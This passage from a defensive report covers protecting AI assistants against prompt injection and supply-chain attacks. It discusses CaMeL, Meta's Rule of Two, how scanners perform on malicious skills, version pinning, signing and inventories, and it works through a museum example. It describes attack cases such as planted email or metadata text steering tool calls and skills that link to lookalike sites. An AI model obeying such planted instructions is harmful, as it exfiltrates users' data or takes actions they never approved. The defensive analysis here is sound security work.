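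The attacker can still corrupt a value. The email might cause the quarantined model to return a different address, and the program would then try to send the timetable there. An earlier design by Willison separated the two models but did not cover this problem. CaMeL adds the records and policies to deal with it. If the secretary had asked to send the membership list to a committee member, a policy could block sending it to anyone not allowed to read it, regardless of how their address got into the program.

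CaMeL is more like a parameterised SQL query than defences that rely on the model's judgement are. An email can supply a value but not a command. If the interpreter and policies are correct, an attacker cannot weaken this protection by finding better wording, as they can with a model's trained resistance.

CaMeL has done well in early tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which assistants carry out tasks with tools while attackers plant instructions in the data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks and performed the tasks about as well as an ordinary assistant. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the drop in completed tasks as "comparatively modest" and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. The paper also finds CaMeL much more secure than marking untrusted text, repeating the user's request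 after it or limiting the available tools.

CaMeL's drawbacks probably vary a lot with the task. Sending a timetable takes a predictable series of steps. But if a programmer asks an assistant to follow a project's setup guide, the steps are in the guide, so the planning model can't write them down in advance. Coding assistants do much of their work this way, so CaMeL is hardest to use in the products that many of the attacks targeted.

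Someone also has to write the policies, which must be strict enough to stop corrupted values but loose enough to allow legitimate work. The policies apply to each call only when the program reaches it, so a plan can fail after earlier steps have already changed something. *CaMeLoT* proposes using temporal logic, a formal way to state rules about the order of events, to check a plan before it runs.

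CaMeL also needs a clear line between trusted instructions and untrusted data. The planning model has to know what each tool does, so a poisoned tool description could reach it unless a developer reviews the descriptions first. Skills and Context7's custom rules are even harder to classify as one or the other, because users install or fetch them to influence what the assistant does. CaMeL also has no effect on code inside a tool, such as the line in `postmark-mcp` that copied every email.

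PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft has developed FIDES, which also tracks how information moves through an assistant and uses fixed rules to block forbidden flows.

### Meta's Rule of Two

A developer who can't rebuild an assistant around CaMeL can still restrict which abilities it has at the same time. In October 2025, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposed that an assistant should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

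- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta, which concerns data theft. The rule is broader because its third property also includes actions such as deleting files or making payments. The rule could therefore cover the choir assistant that cancels hall bookings after reading a stranger's email, but only if the developer counts the booking system as sensitive. Otherwise the assistant has only two of the properties and complies with the rule.

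Meta explains how a developer might remove each property. An email assistant could read messages only from trusted senders. A research assistant could browse freely in a sandbox with no private data. A travel assistant could read the web and the user's details but ask before booking anything or paying a deposit. It could also refuse to open web addresses it composed itself, which would stop it from hiding stolen data in an address.

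Sorting senders by trust is the least secure of these options. The Hades worm spread through repositories belonging to the victim's own colleagues, and a friend's hijacked email account would also be treated as trusted.

An assistant may also switch between combinations of capabilities during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens any private files. The switch must be one-way, because untrusted text from the web stays in the context and could take effect as soon as the assistant could communicate again.

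If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires supervision by a person or another reliable check. The rule is weakest here, because many people want an assistant for such tasks, and the study of 1,053 testers suggests that a person clicking through requests is not a reliable check. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning blindly and that human approval doesn't suit assistants working in the background. It planned to study whether other AI systems could do the supervising.

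Auto mode does something similar in a widely used product, though Anthropic does not present it as applying Meta's rule. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on three of its paid plans. Where it is the default, a classifier will make most of the approval decisions that people used to make.

### The Ask Gordon attacks against each defence

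In both attacks on Ask Gordon, a stranger's text led the model to generate a tool call, the tool ran without confirmation, and data could then leave the machine. The table shows the step at which each defence would stop the attack.

| Defence | Step it would break | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human confirmation | The tool runs | The user approves by reflex or has already approved the tool for the session |
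| Automatic approval | The tool runs | The classifier misses the call |
| Least privilege | The tool runs, if it executes a command | Read-only access still exposes keys and settings |
| Sandboxing | The tool runs, in part | The assistant needs control of Docker, which can give control of the whole machine |
| Limits on outgoing traffic | Data leaves the machine | An approved site accepts the stolen data |
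| Training the model | The model generates the call, in most attempts | The attacker finds wording that works |
| CaMeL | The model generates the call | The text can still make the assistant's description of the image false |
| Rule of Two | The tool runs or data leaves, depending on which ability the developer removes | The user's question needs all three abilities |

With CaMeL, the plan for describing a container image would be to fetch its metadata, summarise it and show the summary. A label in the metadata could not add a command to that plan. The assistant also couldn't follow a legitimate reference to further documentation unless the plan allowed for it.

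A developer could also stop the assistant from reading strangers' text, but then it couldn't describe a stranger's image. Removing private data is easier, because the assistant doesn't need the user's build logs, environment variables or chat history to explain what an unfamiliar image contains. Docker could have the assistant answer such questions in a separate session without access to any of these, which would have left the attackers in both cases with almost nothing to steal.

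That wouldn't work for a user who wants to know why the same image keeps crashing on their machine. The assistant needs both the stranger's text and the private logs to answer, so the remaining option under Meta's rule is to restrict what it can change or send out.

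## Defences in the supply chain: review, pinning, signing and inventories

Before a component reaches the assistant, a company can also scan it, pin it to one version, check who built it and record where it is installed. Engineers developed these measures for ordinary code, and most work less well on text.

### What scanners catch

A scanner compares a component with patterns from known attacks, such as a command that downloads a program and immediately runs it. Some scanners also use a language model to assess the text. A clean result means only that the scanner found nothing it recognised.

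Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, tested scanners on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MaliciousSkillBench*, combined 13 public collections and tested on 839 malicious and 545 benign skills. They also trained simple text classifiers, and took the test skills from collections not used in training.

| Tested by | Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
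|---|---|---:|---:|
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Cisco, default settings | 91% | 55% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Cisco with a small language model | 85% | 67% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Their own system, which also runs the skill | 85% | 8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Cisco, serious alerts only | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | SkillSpector without its language model | 0% | 0.6% |
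| Wang and colleagues | Their best trained classifier | 95.6% | 62.4% |

The results for Cisco's scanner differ so much partly because the two teams used different settings. Truong-Le and colleagues counted a skill as malicious if the scanner raised any alert. The other team counted only alerts rated high or critical, and scanned only the skill's main instructions. A vendor could truthfully advertise a 91% detection rate for a scanner that also flags more than half of harmless skills.

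The trained classifier flagged 9.4% of benign skills as malicious when the test skills came from the same collections as its training data, and 62.4% when they came from other collections. It had probably learned the style of particular collections as well as signs of malice.

False alarms matter because somebody has to check them. ClawHub grew by about 350 skills a day between March and June 2026. If 1% of those were malicious, Cisco's default settings would flag about three malicious skills a day and 190 harmless ones. Truong-Le and colleagues' system would also flag about three malicious skills a day, and 29 harmless ones.

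Their system runs each skill in a sandbox, where an assistant carries out the harmless steps and only records the dangerous ones. Using the skill's text alone, the system caught 54 of the 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 21 of the 60 benign ones. Adding the sandbox records raised the number caught to 63 and reduced the number wrongly flagged to five. Adding pattern matches as well brought the number caught to 68.

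The comparison with Cisco is less fair because the researchers' system used a far larger language model. Each sandbox run lasted at most five minutes, so it might miss an attack that waits longer.

ClawHub displays results from three scanners, including VirusTotal. Xiong and Zhang (2026) found in *After the Party* that the three disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they all covered, or 38%. Two people then reviewed a sample of 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The best scanner flagged 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed attention, and the worst flagged 22%. The reviewers also flagged skills that raised privacy or financial concerns, so these percentages are not malware detection rates. The estimates apply only to the 276 skills from which the sample came.

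The same scanner's results can also vary between studies. VirusTotal flagged 36% of ClawHub skills in Holzbauer and colleagues' data, but fewer than 8% in Xiong and Zhang's. The studies covered different periods and may have counted verdicts differently.

Some scanners for MCP servers check only the list of tools that a server advertises. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's MCP scanner on sessions with servers that the researchers had tampered with. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the malicious sessions and 16.3% of the others, so an alert was no evidence of an attack. It missed reworded injections and any change made only in the server's code, as in `postmark-mcp`.

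### Why prose is harder to scan than code

A scanner can search for the operations that code needs to steal a file, such as opening the file and sending it somewhere. Written instructions with the same effect are harder to scan for, because they can be worded in countless ways and an honest author might write the same sentence. Hoppe explains that AIR's web-design skill linked to a lookalike of the website for Stitch, Google's design tool. To detect the fake, a scanner would have needed the address of Google's real site.

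Benign skills also do many things that look suspicious, such as installing software and using access keys. In Truong-Le and colleagues' test, a general-purpose scanner for malicious code raised an average of 11.7 alerts on benign skills and 6.3 on malicious ones. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) found the same problem in an MCP server scanner, which often treated ordinary file access as evidence of a compromise.

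An attack may also be spread across several places. Truong-Le and colleagues cite a study of skills that leaked credentials, in which 76.3% of cases could be understood only by reading the description and the code together. They describe skills that contain no malware but lead a coding assistant to recommend a package the attacker has chosen. Other researchers have hidden instructions in images or split an attack across several skills that each look harmless.

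Human review can catch some of this, since a person can ask whether an address really belongs to Google, but people are not reliable either. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) cites user studies in which many participants struggled to recognise malicious MCP servers.

### Pinning a version and waiting before an update

Pinning ensures that a company keeps getting the version it reviewed. Docker recommends pinning container images by digest, a hash of the image's contents, because a tag such as `latest` can move to a different image. Pinning by digest would have protected people who already had a clean Trivy image. The company also has to pin the packages that a component depends on. LiteLLM, for example, reached FutureSearch as a dependency of a plugin.

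Pinning a version does not make it safe. If the reviewer missed an attack, every machine will keep installing it. AIR's skill and Plugin4Shell also exposed two gaps in pinning: outside documents can still change, and the installer may not check what it received.

Docker also recommends waiting about three days before installing new versions, because most malicious releases disappear within hours. When attackers hijacked axios, a widely used JavaScript package, their versions stayed online for about three hours. The delay works less well against attacks like `postmark-mcp` and the copied skills on skills.sh, which went unnoticed for more than a week.

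Waiting also delays security fixes, and with a flaw like Ni8mare even three days could be too long. A sensible rule would exempt fixes that the vendor says are urgent, but Docker and Anthropic both released fixes described earlier without saying they were urgent.

### What signatures and build records prove

A digital signature shows that whoever controls a particular key or account approved a file, and that nobody has changed the file since. Sigstore is a free service that lets developers and build systems sign software with an existing online identity, such as a GitHub account. It records the signatures in a public log, where a developer can look for ones they did not make.

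Build provenance is a signed record of how a file was made, including which source code and build system were used. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that grades how hard such a record is to forge. At Build Level 3, the build system must isolate each build and keep the signing keys away from the project's own build steps. Docker says its hardened container images, which it builds from source, meet this level.

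Build records help when an attacker has stolen a publishing password but doesn't control the normal build. A user who accepted only files with a valid record from LiteLLM's own build would have rejected the malicious versions, though this works only if the project publishes such records for every release. Build records also provided one of the warning signs in the KICS attack.

Signatures and provenance records do not help when the malicious code or text is in the genuine source. An accurate record for the tampered Amazon Q release would have listed AWS's own code as its source. Likewise, the publisher of a malicious skill can sign it under their own name. Xiong and Zhang note that signed provenance has a narrow scope and does not certify safety or behaviour.

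### Inventories of AI components

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software and their versions. When somebody discloses an attack, the list lets a company find the affected machines quickly, but it doesn't prevent the attack. After the LiteLLM attack, a company with a complete list could have searched it for the two malicious versions, including copies that other packages had brought in. Docker recommends generating the list automatically whenever a company builds an image, and signing it.

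An inventory for AI assistants has to cover more than packages. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* counts training data, models, infrastructure and outside services as parts of the AI supply chain. The attacks on coding assistants are a reason to add skills, plugins, MCP servers and each repository's configuration files. The company also needs to check periodically what is actually installed, because assistants can install components themselves and withdrawn skills stay on users' machines.

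Version numbers are less useful for components that depend on outside content. An inventory would have listed the same version of AIR's skill before and after AIR changed the linked page. If the inventory also recorded the web addresses each skill uses, a company could at least find everyone who had installed a skill linked to that page.

### Curated catalogues

A curated catalogue offers a smaller set of components that somebody has selected or checked. Docker maintains more than 300 images of MCP servers, whereas ClawHub listed 65,175 skills in June 2026. Users depend on the curator to choose well and to check each update. Docker warns that most marketplaces for developer tools do not review updates after the first publication.

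A catalogue listing is therefore only as informative as the check behind it, as AIR's skill showed. Users can't rely on stars and comments instead, since Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of ClawHub skills had neither. They suggest that a marketplace should show which version of a skill was reviewed, when, and whether a person or a program reviewed it.

Carefully reviewing part of a large marketplace could still protect many people. The most popular tenth of ClawHub's skills accounted for 47% of downloads, so reviewing about 6,500 skills would cover almost half of all downloads. A company can also keep approved copies of components on an internal server and block the public registries. Either way, users lose access to some useful components, and some users may look for a way around the rule.

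### Servers that run on the publisher's machines

Publishers host many MCP servers themselves, so the assistant connects over the internet and the program never reaches the user's machine. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OX Security found this arrangement for 67% of the MCP servers it surveyed. OX Security could identify who owned the source for only 70% of the servers, compared with 93% of npm packages.

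The user of a remote server can't inspect the running code or pin a version, and the publisher can change the server between two requests. The publisher may show its source code on GitHub, but the user can't confirm that the server runs it. Signatures and SBOMs can't confirm this either, because they describe files that the user never receives.

An advantage of a remote server is that its code doesn't run on the user's machine, so it can't open files there by itself and receives only what the assistant sends. The publisher can also fix a flaw for everyone at once. The main danger is that the server's tool descriptions or results will lead the model to send more than it should.

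Invariant's check for changed tool descriptions still works with a remote server, but it can't detect a change in what the server does with the data. To guard against such a change, the user has to rely on limited credentials, logs and the publisher's honesty.

### What official guidance asks for

In December 2025 OWASP (2025), a software security non-profit, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of major risks with more than 100 contributors. Its fourth entry, ASI04, is "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities". Aikido, a security company, summarises the recommended measures as signed manifests, curated registries, pinning, sandboxing and a way to switch off a compromised component quickly.

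OWASP's example for ASI04 is the attack through GitHub's MCP server. Signing and pinning would not have prevented it, because the server was genuine and the hostile text was in a public issue. OWASP lists the Amazon Q attack under tool misuse, although the attacker had tampered with an official release. A company that used only ASI04 as a checklist for supply chain attacks would miss relevant advice elsewhere in the Top 10.

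The most detailed government advice is in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The agency wrote it with CISA, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the UK's NCSC and their counterparts in Canada and New Zealand, and CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The guidance advises organisations to:

- check that third-party components come from trusted sources and are up to date;
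- keep a registry of trusted components;
- allow only approved tools and versions, and verify them regularly;
- consult CISA's documents on SBOMs when buying these systems;
- log which tools an assistant uses, and what results they return;
- write tool descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language.

The last item is unusual and deals directly with text. The agencies warn that models more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. A standard format would make odd instructions easier to notice, but only in descriptions that the organisation can write or reject.

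The agencies also advise organisations to use such systems only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Many companies already go much further, for example by connecting assistants to customer records. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice to validate third-party tools and limit permissions.

These measures are advice. The NSA says organisations, including those in defence, are "encouraged" to adopt them. By contrast, when CISA added an n8n flaw to its catalogue of exploited flaws, US federal agencies had to deal with it by a fixed date. New Business also cites ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard that sets baseline security requirements for AI systems. Such a standard normally binds a company only if a law or contract requires it, so a buyer who wants an SBOM from a supplier should require one in the contract.

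### A worked decision: one node, one skill and one remote server

Suppose a museum's web team wants to add three components: an n8n community node that copies ticket sales into a spreadsheet, a skill that teaches the team's coding assistant to build accessible web pages, and a remote MCP server that lets an office assistant draft the museum's newsletter.

The team should first ask whether it needs the community node. n8n's built-in node for sending requests to any web service may be enough to fetch the sales figures without third-party code. If it isn't, the team should prefer a node that n8n has verified, check that the package matches its public source code, and pin the exact version and its dependencies. It can then test the node with a dummy account and watch where the data goes.

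Community nodes have the same access as n8n, so the node should run on a separate n8n server that holds no other credentials. The ticket account should have permission only to read sales, and the server should be able to contact only the ticket seller and the spreadsheet service. The node could still misuse the sales data it needs, for example by writing it to an attacker's spreadsheet on the approved service. The team also has to keep updating n8n, because pinning the node doesn't fix flaws in n8n.

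Someone should read every file in the skill's folder and check who owns each web address. A scan is also worth running, but a clean result should not replace reading the files. The team can then save the reviewed copy in its own repository, with local copies of any documents the skill needs, and remove instructions to fetch anything else. The team should test the skill in a sandbox with fake credentials before using it on the museum's website.

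The reviewer might still miss a plausible sentence, such as one recommending a package that an attacker controls. For a short skill like this one, the team could avoid most of that risk by following Hoppe's advice to write its own. Guidance on accessible web pages is easy to find, and writing a page of instructions may take less time than checking a stranger's folder.

The team can't review or pin the remote server, so the choice of publisher matters most. The safest choice is probably the company that already sends the newsletter, since it has the subscribers' addresses anyway. The team should get the server's address from that company's website, not from a marketplace, and create a login that can draft newsletters but can't send anything or export subscribers. A member of staff can send each issue from the company's website.

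The publisher, or someone who breaks into its systems, could still change the server without warning and read whatever the assistant sends it. The team can reduce the harm by keeping other private files out of these sessions and reviewing any change to the tool descriptions.

The three components also need to run in separate sessions. If the newsletter server returns readers' replies, it brings strangers' text into the assistant's context. If the same session also had the ticket data and permission to publish web pages, one of those replies could lead the assistant to post the data on the museum's website, even if all three components were genuine.
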